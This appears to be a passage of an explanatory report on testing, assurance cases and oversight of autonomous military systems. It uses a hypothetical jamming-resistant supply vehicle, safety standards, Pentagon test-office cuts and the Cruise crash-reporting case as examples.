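| The software detects the loss within 1 second | The receiver reports a lost signal, and the software checks ten times a second | 299 runs with simulated jamming through a cable, with a slowest detection of 0.7 seconds | The jammer drowns out the signal completely |
| The computed error is never smaller than the true error | The software uses the fastest growth found on any surface | Laser-tracker measurements on asphalt, cobbles and mud with a full load | The town has no rougher surface |
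| The vehicle stops before the true error reaches 1 m | The errors from driving, detection and braking add up to less than 1 m | Brake tests on wet cobbles, never weaker than 2 m/s² | Mechanics maintain the brakes |
| It hits nobody while stopping | The lidar and camera detect people without using radio signals | Range runs with dummies | Neither sensor fails at the same time |
| It blocks no important entrance | It carries a list of stopping places no more than 70 m apart | A survey of the route on foot | The list is up to date |

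The argument in the third row is a sum. Detecting the loss up to a second late adds 0.06 m of error, and braking from 5 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, which adds 0.15 m:

0.75 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.96 m

From the same figures, the vehicle can travel about 74 m after it loses the signal. It covers up to 67.5 m in the 13.5 seconds before braking and another 6.25 m while stopping. The earlier estimate that stopping places on cobbles could be 80 m apart allowed no time for detection or braking, so the case uses 70 m. If they were 80 m apart, the vehicle would stop short of the next one in about one signal loss in 13, when the signal disappeared just after it had passed a stopping place. A short trial could easily miss this problem, but anyone who does the calculation will find it.

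The developer also has to argue that these five claims are enough. One check is to compare them with STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. The table doesn't cover a stop that ends too soon. If the jammer pauses, the receiver reports a signal again and the vehicle may drive off, even though the new signal could be false. The case therefore needs a sixth claim, that the vehicle stays stopped until its software has checked the restored signal against other sensors. Recovery tests would provide the evidence.

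Suppose separate tests show, at 95% confidence, that each of the six claims holds in at least 99% of losses. The top claim could still be false because the six kinds of failure could add up to 6% of losses. The confidence that all six figures are right could also be as low as 70%. The Department of Defense lists the difficulty of working out overall confidence among the method's drawbacks. The simplest solution is to add 299 complete runs without a failure, from the loss of the signal to the checked recovery, because they support the 99% figure directly. The narrower claims are still useful because they explain why the vehicle should succeed and, if the army fits different tyres, show which measurements to repeat.

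### The known doubts in that case

| Doubt | Developer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A weak jammer makes the signal come and go, which resets the error count | The count resets only after the software has checked the signal for ten seconds | Closed after runs with an intermittent signal |
| The vehicle is already 0.3 m off its path when the signal disappears | The count starts at 0.3 m, so the vehicle stops within about 49 m | Open: some stopping places are too far apart |
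| Shelling has made a street rougher than any test surface | None yet | Open: the vehicle may use only streets that someone has inspected |
| Someone is lying in the road | The lidar finds most people lying down, but not all | Open: a soldier must walk alongside |
| An enemy sends a false signal instead of blocking the true one | The claim covers only lost signals | Excluded: spoofing needs its own case |

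Each doubt limits the approval until the developer resolves it. For example, the developer could space the stopping places 45 m apart, or the army could restrict the vehicle to streets where it can stop anywhere without blocking anything.

The exclusion in the last row is the easiest to overlook. A hurried commander who reads that the vehicle "stops safely when satellite navigation is lost" may assume it can cope with any attack on its navigation. The developer should put the exclusion next to the top claim, on the first page.

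### UL 4600 and standard 00-56

The American guidebook recommends assurance cases but does not require them. It advises developers to build the case alongside the system. For the machine-learned parts, it points them to a process called AMLAS. It also warns that a thorough case takes a lot of time and can become hard to manage.

British defence suppliers have worked with safety cases for much longer. Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for managing safety, binds a supplier when the contract includes it. Under its definition, a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a supply vehicle in a depot therefore does not cover its use in a bombarded town. The definition in the Department of Defense guidebook is very similar but omits "comprehensible", perhaps the most useful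 word for a commander who has an hour to read the document. In British practice, suppliers are also expected to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a second antenna would make the vehicle harder to jam, the supplier has to fit one or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. It requires a safety case and provides long lists of topics and common mistakes that the case has to address, which makes it harder to forget something like maintenance or people who behave unusually. It sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular road tests.

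UL 4600 also calls for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. For the supply vehicle, the army could place surveyed markers along the route and record each time the true error exceeds the computed one. A single occurrence would disprove the second claim in the table, even if the vehicle stopped safely and nobody noticed a problem.

### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

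A United Nations forum adopted new rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 in two parallel texts, which makes their legal status easy to misread. One is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum's vote formally establishes such a regulation, and each signatory should then begin adopting some or all of it into national law.

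The other text is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including European Union members and Japan. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the new framework would probably enter into force in about a month, but the binding text will take longer. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot enter into force before late January 2027. It was still a draft in December 2026.

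Both texts centre on a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Developers also need to justify how they compare the system with a human driver. Draft guidance for the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define that driver and apply the comparison, without favouring a particular method. The comparison sets a high standard for the loss of satellite navigation, because a careful truck driver whose navigation screen goes blank may take a wrong turn but will not drift onto the pavement.

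Shortly before the vote, negotiators considered amendments that would suit a military programme well. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists duties to document the limits of each set of simulation tools and to describe how the vehicle responds to failures, including its fallback and backup systems. Inside Global Tech adds that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer could argue that deliberate jamming on a civilian road is too rare to count as reasonably foreseeable, but an army could not argue that about a town near the front.

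### The Red Cross standard and the UN weapons talks

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This requirement concerns the weapon's effects rather than every detail of its software. A weapon with an opaque neural network might therefore meet it under narrow limits on targets, time and area. Simple, fully documented rules might not be enough if the weapon searched a city for a week.

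The ICRC's word "sufficiently" leaves room for dispute. A commander needs to know what an attack is likely to hit, a lawyer needs to know how often it will hit something else, and an investigator needs to find out afterwards why it did. The same information about a weapon could be enough for one of them and far too little for the others. A treaty that adopted the standard would have to specify who must understand what, or each government would decide for itself.

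No such treaty is close. In 2023, governments told a UN group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but testers could not score a system against that phrase without further definition. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the November conference in Geneva as a chance for states to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument.

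The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran until almost 5 a.m. the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most states at the conference wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but all 128 parties had to agree, and the United States and Russia opposed it. The conference settled on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

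The new mandate makes some progress by moving from formulating elements to elaborating an instrument. But any one party can still block the text, and the Guardian noted that the convention had produced no new weapons law in 30 years. For the foreseeable future, a weapons developer will have to explain its system to its own government because national rules require it, or because a lawyer refuses to approve the weapon without an explanation.

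### Whether anyone must explain a learned model

The supply vehicle's pedestrian detector is a neural network with millions of numerical settings adjusted during training. An engineer can print every setting and still be unable to explain why the network detected one person and missed another. People disagree about whether that matters if the detector does well in tests.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, argues that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing conclusions about situations they have not tested. Suppose a detector finds people partly by the shadows at their feet. It could pass every trial on sunny days and then miss people under cloud. A team that knew about the shadows would know to test in cloudy weather, while a team that had only the test score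 would find the problem only if it happened to test under cloud. An enemy who discovered the weakness first could exploit it.

The opposing view is that good results are enough, and medicine offers some support. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out the main way it relieves pain. Armies also trust drivers without examining their brains. Explanations can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture a network is supposed to have relied on. Some methods produced similar highlights even after the researchers replaced the network's learned settings with random ones, so those highlights could not have explained what the network had learned.

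The comparison with medicine is weaker in war because an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out, while no one deliberately changes patients' bodies to make a drug fail. The comparison with drivers is also imperfect, because testers can safely assume much more about people than about a learned model. Someone who brakes for a child in a red coat will almost certainly brake for one in a reflective jacket, but the Honda in the night-time braking tests shows that a machine may not.

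An explanation is most convincing when it correctly predicts the result of a new test. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers obtain a model of what drives the system's decisions, then verify and validate it. For example, if engineers conclude that a person detector relies on leg movement, it should do worse with wheelchair users and people in long coats. The team could run 50 trials with each group. If the detector does as well with these groups as with other people, the engineers should discard the explanation. If it does worse, they have found a dangerous weakness that an average score might have hidden.

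How much explanation the approver should demand depends on what other safeguards the system has. The approver can treat the supply vehicle's detector as a black box, as the XQ-58A's test team did with its neural networks, because a simple monitor can stop the vehicle whenever something is in the way. For a slow unarmed vehicle, behavioural tests of the detector and a full explanation of the monitor would be reasonable evidence. A weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier is much harder to guard against, because no simple monitor can tell the two apart. The case for demanding an explanation of the model is strongest for such a weapon, but current methods are least able to provide one there.

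### Recording what happens inside the system

Recording a system's internal states is a more modest aim than explaining its network. The Department of Defense calls such recording "cognitive instrumentation". Tools inside the system log what it perceived, which options it considered and what it decided, so that testers can tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a bad sensor.

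Suppose the supply vehicle loses satellite navigation on the range and stops 1.4 m from its planned path. The log could point to the cause:

| What the log shows when the vehicle stops | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A computed error of only 0.5 m | The assumed error growth is too slow for this surface |
| A computed error of 1.4 m and no braking command | The stopping rule has a fault |
| A braking command at 0.75 m, but wheels that kept turning for ten seconds | The brakes have a fault |

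Recording data every tenth of a second produces 8,000 log entries per trip and about 2.4 million over 299 trips, not counting pictures or lidar scans. The Department of Defense warns that the volume of data can overwhelm testers and that recording tools are expensive to build in. It also cautions that recording may not be enough to make AI components understandable. For example, the log can show that the detector gave a person a score of 0.2, below the braking threshold, but not why the score was so low.

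Recording can also alter the system, because writing the log takes processing time. If the team switches the recorder off before fielding, the vehicle's software will run with different timing than it did in the tests. It is safer to leave the recorder on, or to repeat some of the tests without it.

Porter and colleagues recommend building recording into the system so that testers can also collect data from exercises and real missions. They compare the early fielding of a difficult system with the training of hospital doctors, who start with the least risky tasks under supervision. While the system operates under similar restrictions, it computes what it would have done with more freedom. During its escorted trips at 1.5 m/s, the supply vehicle could record when it would have braked at 5 m/s. These records would be useful but incomplete, because pedestrians might react differently to a faster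 vehicle.

The United Nations regulation would also require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. For a military vehicle, the log has to survive a fire, and an enemy who captures the vehicle should not be able to read it.

### The Nimrod Review

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably leaked and reached a hot air duct.

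BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The review found that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, having flown for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

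Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because a developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The pressure to find a system safe is probably greater for a new autonomous vehicle than for an old aircraft, since the developer may lose the contract if the case fails.

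The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the equipment write them. A new name won't change much by itself, but a 20-page case that the vehicle's mechanics helped write is more likely to mention that mud gets into the brakes than a 2,000-page case by a consultant who has never seen the vehicle.

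It also matters when developers write the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* observes that they have often written it last, when the design is complete and a serious objection would be very expensive to resolve. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing the argument together with the driving functions. If the supply vehicle's team had written its case early, it could have moved the stopping places by changing a few lines on a plan. Moving them after delivery might require soldiers to survey the town again under fire.

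A list of known doubts addresses Leveson's criticism most directly, because it requires the developer to look for reasons the claim might be false. But a developer can fill the list with easy doubts and leave out the one that would delay delivery, so someone outside the programme must be able to add to it.

Approvers could also go back to fixed tests with pass marks, which are harder to evade by argument. A developer either passes the FAA's test for a lost control link or fails it. But a fixed list covers only the failures its writers thought of, and a developer can design a system just to pass the test, as Kidd and Spivey feared car makers might do with pedestrian dummies. A military approver would do best to require a short list of failure tests and an assurance case for everything the list leaves out.

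An approver who suspects that a case is only paperwork can ask what it changed. Work on the supply vehicle's case led to stopping places that were closer together, a check before the vehicle drives off again, and a ban on driving in streets that nobody had inspected. If a developer has spent a year on a case and cannot name one change to the design, the tests or the operating conditions, it is more likely that nobody was looking for faults than that the vehicle was excellent from the start.

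## Who should judge the explanation, and what may be kept secret?

The supply vehicle's developer earns money if the army accepts the vehicle, so it shouldn't be the only judge of its own assurance case. The programme office that manages the purchase wants delivery on time, and a commander who is short of drivers may want the vehicle even sooner. An independent tester has less to gain if the vehicle passes. The legislators who approve the funding and the residents who live beside the route don't usually see the raw evidence.

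These readers need different information about the same failures:

| Reader | Sensor failure | Wrong map | Jamming and spoofing | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every fault, with the raw log | Which map error caused which wrong turn | The exact signal that misled the receiver | Every person the detector missed, with the picture |
| Programme office | The cost of a better sensor | Who will update the map, and how often | Whether a second antenna is worth its price | Whether the vehicle meets the contract's pass mark |
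| Independent tester | Which faults the developer left out | The age and source of the test maps | How closely the test jammer resembles the enemy's | Whether the developer trained the detector on the test pictures |
| Commander | What the vehicle does when its camera fails | How old a map may be | Where the vehicle may stop without a signal | Which streets need an escort |
| Legislature | Which serious faults remain at purchase | Whether anyone is responsible for the map | Whether the trials used modern jammers | How many people the vehicle has hurt |
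| Public | Whether the vehicle stops when it can't see | How to report a mistake on the map | Whether it can stop without an operator | How to stay safe near it, and whom to call after an accident |

More detail doesn't always help. A commander given the whole receiver log may overlook the one restriction that matters, to keep the vehicle out of streets nobody has inspected. But a resident told only that the vehicle is 99% reliable won't learn that it may fail to detect someone lying in the road.

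### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon test director's office, in 1983. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, one reason was that troops in Vietnam had carried the M16 rifle despite known faults that could stop it firing.

The armed services run their own operational tests. DOT&E reviews and approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, assesses the results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that the military testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders have incentives to field weapons quickly.

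On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote in the memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

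The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects a year later in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By GAO's count, DOT&E had the following authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
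| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cuts differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians. Land warfare, the area most likely to cover a supply vehicle, had recovered least by January.

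The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Before the cuts, each civilian post covered about three programmes on average. With the shorter list, each would cover almost six if there were 30 posts and just under four if there were 45. These averages leave out the contractors who had helped with analysis.

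The loss of expertise may matter more than the average workload. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given programmes in fields they didn't know, and Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare as one of the gaps. An official without that background could approve a trial of the supply vehicle against a 20-year-old jammer without realising how little the trial proves.

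Many fast-track programmes are also outside the office's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route in February 2026. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law requires. They did not tell GAO that this had already happened, though developers under time pressure would have an obvious reason to do it.

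### The dispute over the cuts

Hegseth's aim of faster fielding is reasonable, and GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. GAO had found in 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies needed modernising, partly because they did too little to involve testers early. But early involvement requires staff, and a tester who covers twice as many programmes will probably join each one later.

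In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, object that the Pentagon has never produced an analysis to justify the cuts, and they want Hegseth to reverse them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cite the fall to 30 civilian posts but not the partial recovery that GAO recorded in January. They also point out that a law passed after the cuts requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job.

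The projected saving of $300 million is only 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon has proposed for 2027. Repairing one faulty system bought in large numbers could cost more than $300 million, so the Pentagon should at least have published its reasoning.

### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work and, under the department's test manual, also issues guidance on testing AI. A weakness in that office can therefore affect testers throughout the armed forces.

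GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes problems with staffing and cooperation. In February, the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete.

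A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems they thought collaboration would have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

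GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Some project teams therefore could not answer a basic question about monitoring, but ten selected projects out of 378 can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole department.

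Filling the seven empty posts would probably make testing more consistent across the services. Without shared guidance, the army might count a run as a failure whenever the escort cuts the supply vehicle's power, while the navy excludes such runs from its results. Filling the posts would not put an inspector on every project, because the services do most of the work themselves. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and to define the council's duties and how often it meets.

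### What testers need to see

An independent tester who sees only the finished vehicle and the developer's summary can repeat the developer's tests but may not find what those tests missed.

| What the tester needs | What it could reveal about the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Training data | The detector learned from almost no pictures of people lying down |
| The trained model | A small change to a picture makes the detector miss a person |
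| Software history | The developer changed the braking rule between two trials |
| Raw logs | A brief position error disappears in the developer's averages |
| A reserved test set | The detector does much worse on pictures the developer has never seen |

Access to the training data also lets testers check whether any pictures in the reserved test set were used in training. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test pictures were accidentally included in the training data, and the detector finds the person in all 300. If it finds the person in only 90% of the other 700, its overall score is still 93%. Unless testers can compare the two sets and remove the duplicates, they will underestimate how many people the vehicle misses.

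The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to give testers access to training data, trained models and the associated data rights. It also calls for test organisations to help shape purchase contracts so that they can inspect the developer's computing environment, training methods and safety documents. Its list of contract items omits the vehicle's logs, so a programme should add them.

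A purchase contract can still block this access. If the army buys the supply vehicle as a finished commercial product, it may get the right to use the software but not to inspect it. The manual can't change a contract the army has already signed. The company can then refuse to share its training data, or charge extra for it, and testers may have to treat the whole vehicle as a black box.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their data secret. Collecting and labelling millions of pictures is expensive, and a competitor could use them to build a rival product. Testers can reduce the risk by examining the data on the company's computers and signing agreements not to share the data. The army should settle these terms before it chooses a supplier, while several companies still want the contract and none can easily refuse.

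Testers can lose access to the government's own data too. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages DOT&E's test data under contract. The 2025 cuts stopped work on a support contract, which disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

### The test reports that disappeared

DOT&E published an annual report in March 2026, after the cuts. On 30 July, it removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website, according to *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (Williams, 2026). Readers now officially need a military access card to open them. Williams, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that the removal appears to break federal law, because one statute requires an unclassified annual report to Congress and another requires the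 Pentagon to make such reports public.

The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This danger is real. An enemy might learn which satellite receiver the supply vehicle uses from one document, what its antenna is like from another, and where the antenna sits from a photograph. The enemy could then use all three to work out where to put a jammer.

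But the argument is weak for reports that anyone could have copied years ago. Williams found that people with the direct addresses could still open the files on 17 August, and POGO has since posted its own copies. A foreign intelligence service would have had little trouble getting them. The removal was a greater obstacle to a voter or journalist who didn't know where to look.

The case for secrecy is stronger for new results, especially on jamming. Suppose testers find that the supply vehicle accepts a false position that drifts by less than 3 cm per second. Publishing that number would show an enemy how to steer the vehicle onto the pavement. Publishing the number of jamming runs, and whether the jammers were modern, would reveal much less.

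Most results about civilians should be public. Residents can act on a warning that the vehicle often misses people lying down, and an enemy gains little from it. A rule that maps expire after a day should be public for the same reasons. Results about sensor failures should be only partly public, because an enemy could exploit the exact amount of mud or glare that blinds a camera, but not the fact that the vehicle stops when its camera is blinded.

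### Three ways to limit secrecy

| Approach | Who can check the developer's claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports to legislators | Committee members and staff with security clearance | They depend on what the Pentagon tells them and can't discuss it openly |
| Public summaries | Anyone, but only in outline | The agency under scrutiny chooses what to leave out |
| Outside reviewers with security clearance | Engineers and auditors who can examine the raw data | They need the agency's permission to publish |

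Classified reports are the easiest to arrange, but they work best if someone independent writes them, because legislators rarely have time to check test data themselves. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Congress put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing in 1986 after army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

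Outside reviewers can provide that independence, but the Pentagon can still keep their findings from the public. In July 2026, it blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by declaring the whole report "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) quotes a GAO official who said this had never happened before in two decades of F-35 reviews.

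The best arrangement combines all three. Reviewers with clearance would examine the raw data, send a full report to the congressional committees that already receive notice of waivers, and write a short public summary themselves. The Pentagon could remove a specific detail, such as a frequency, if it gave the committees a reason, but it could not remove the conclusion that the vehicle had failed.

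Every summary should also use the same form. If summaries gave the spoofing result only for vehicles that passed, the enemy would know from a blank space which vehicles to attack. Always withholding that result from the public, and always giving it to the committees, avoids this problem.

### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

Keeping an enemy's options secret is different from staying silent about an accident. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, but its detection system did not register that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 m).

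The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator:

| When | What Cruise did | What NHTSA learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Next morning | Described the crash in a video call and tried to play a recording | Nothing from the description, and that part of the recording did not play |
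| That afternoon | Filed a written report that had to cover events after the crash | Nothing |
| Same day | Sent a copy of the full recording | The recording showed it |
| Ten days after the crash | Filed another report | Nothing, because Cruise did not correct the omission |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also said that Cruise had shown it only part of the event, according to a summary by Luu. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

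Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and, according to Cruise, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the spoken briefings. It also found serious failures of leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that some employees knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who briefed the regulators.

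In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The charge concerned the written record, so it does not directly contradict the law firm's finding about the briefings. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the case if the company breaks its terms. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Losing permission to operate probably hurt the company more than the $2 million in federal penalties.

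While preparing that settlement, Cruise found four earlier crash reports that also needed more detail about what its driving system had done. A regulator that had compared the reports with the recordings might have noticed the pattern sooner.

### Candour after a failure

Cruise gave NHTSA the full recording within a day, but its written account remained wrong. Besides handing over data, a company therefore has to describe the worst part of the event in plain words, make sure the regulator has understood it, and correct the record as soon as anyone finds a mistake.

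Suppose the supply vehicle hits someone, stops, and then drives to its next marked stopping place with the person trapped underneath. A report that ends at the first impact would leave out the fallback's failure. The report should cover every movement until someone switches the vehicle off, and state what the team does not yet know. The team should also add a test in which they place a dummy under the vehicle after a collision and check that the vehicle doesn't move.

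The person who writes the report may not know what the engineers know, as happened at Cruise. The army can reduce that risk by sending a copy of the log to an independent tester within 24 hours, before anyone has agreed on an account of the accident. Any engineer should also be able to contact that tester without a manager's approval.

In wartime, the army may have a good reason to delay publishing where the accident happened or which signal the enemy was jamming. But it has no comparable reason to keep the tester or the victim's family from knowing that the vehicle moved again after it stopped.
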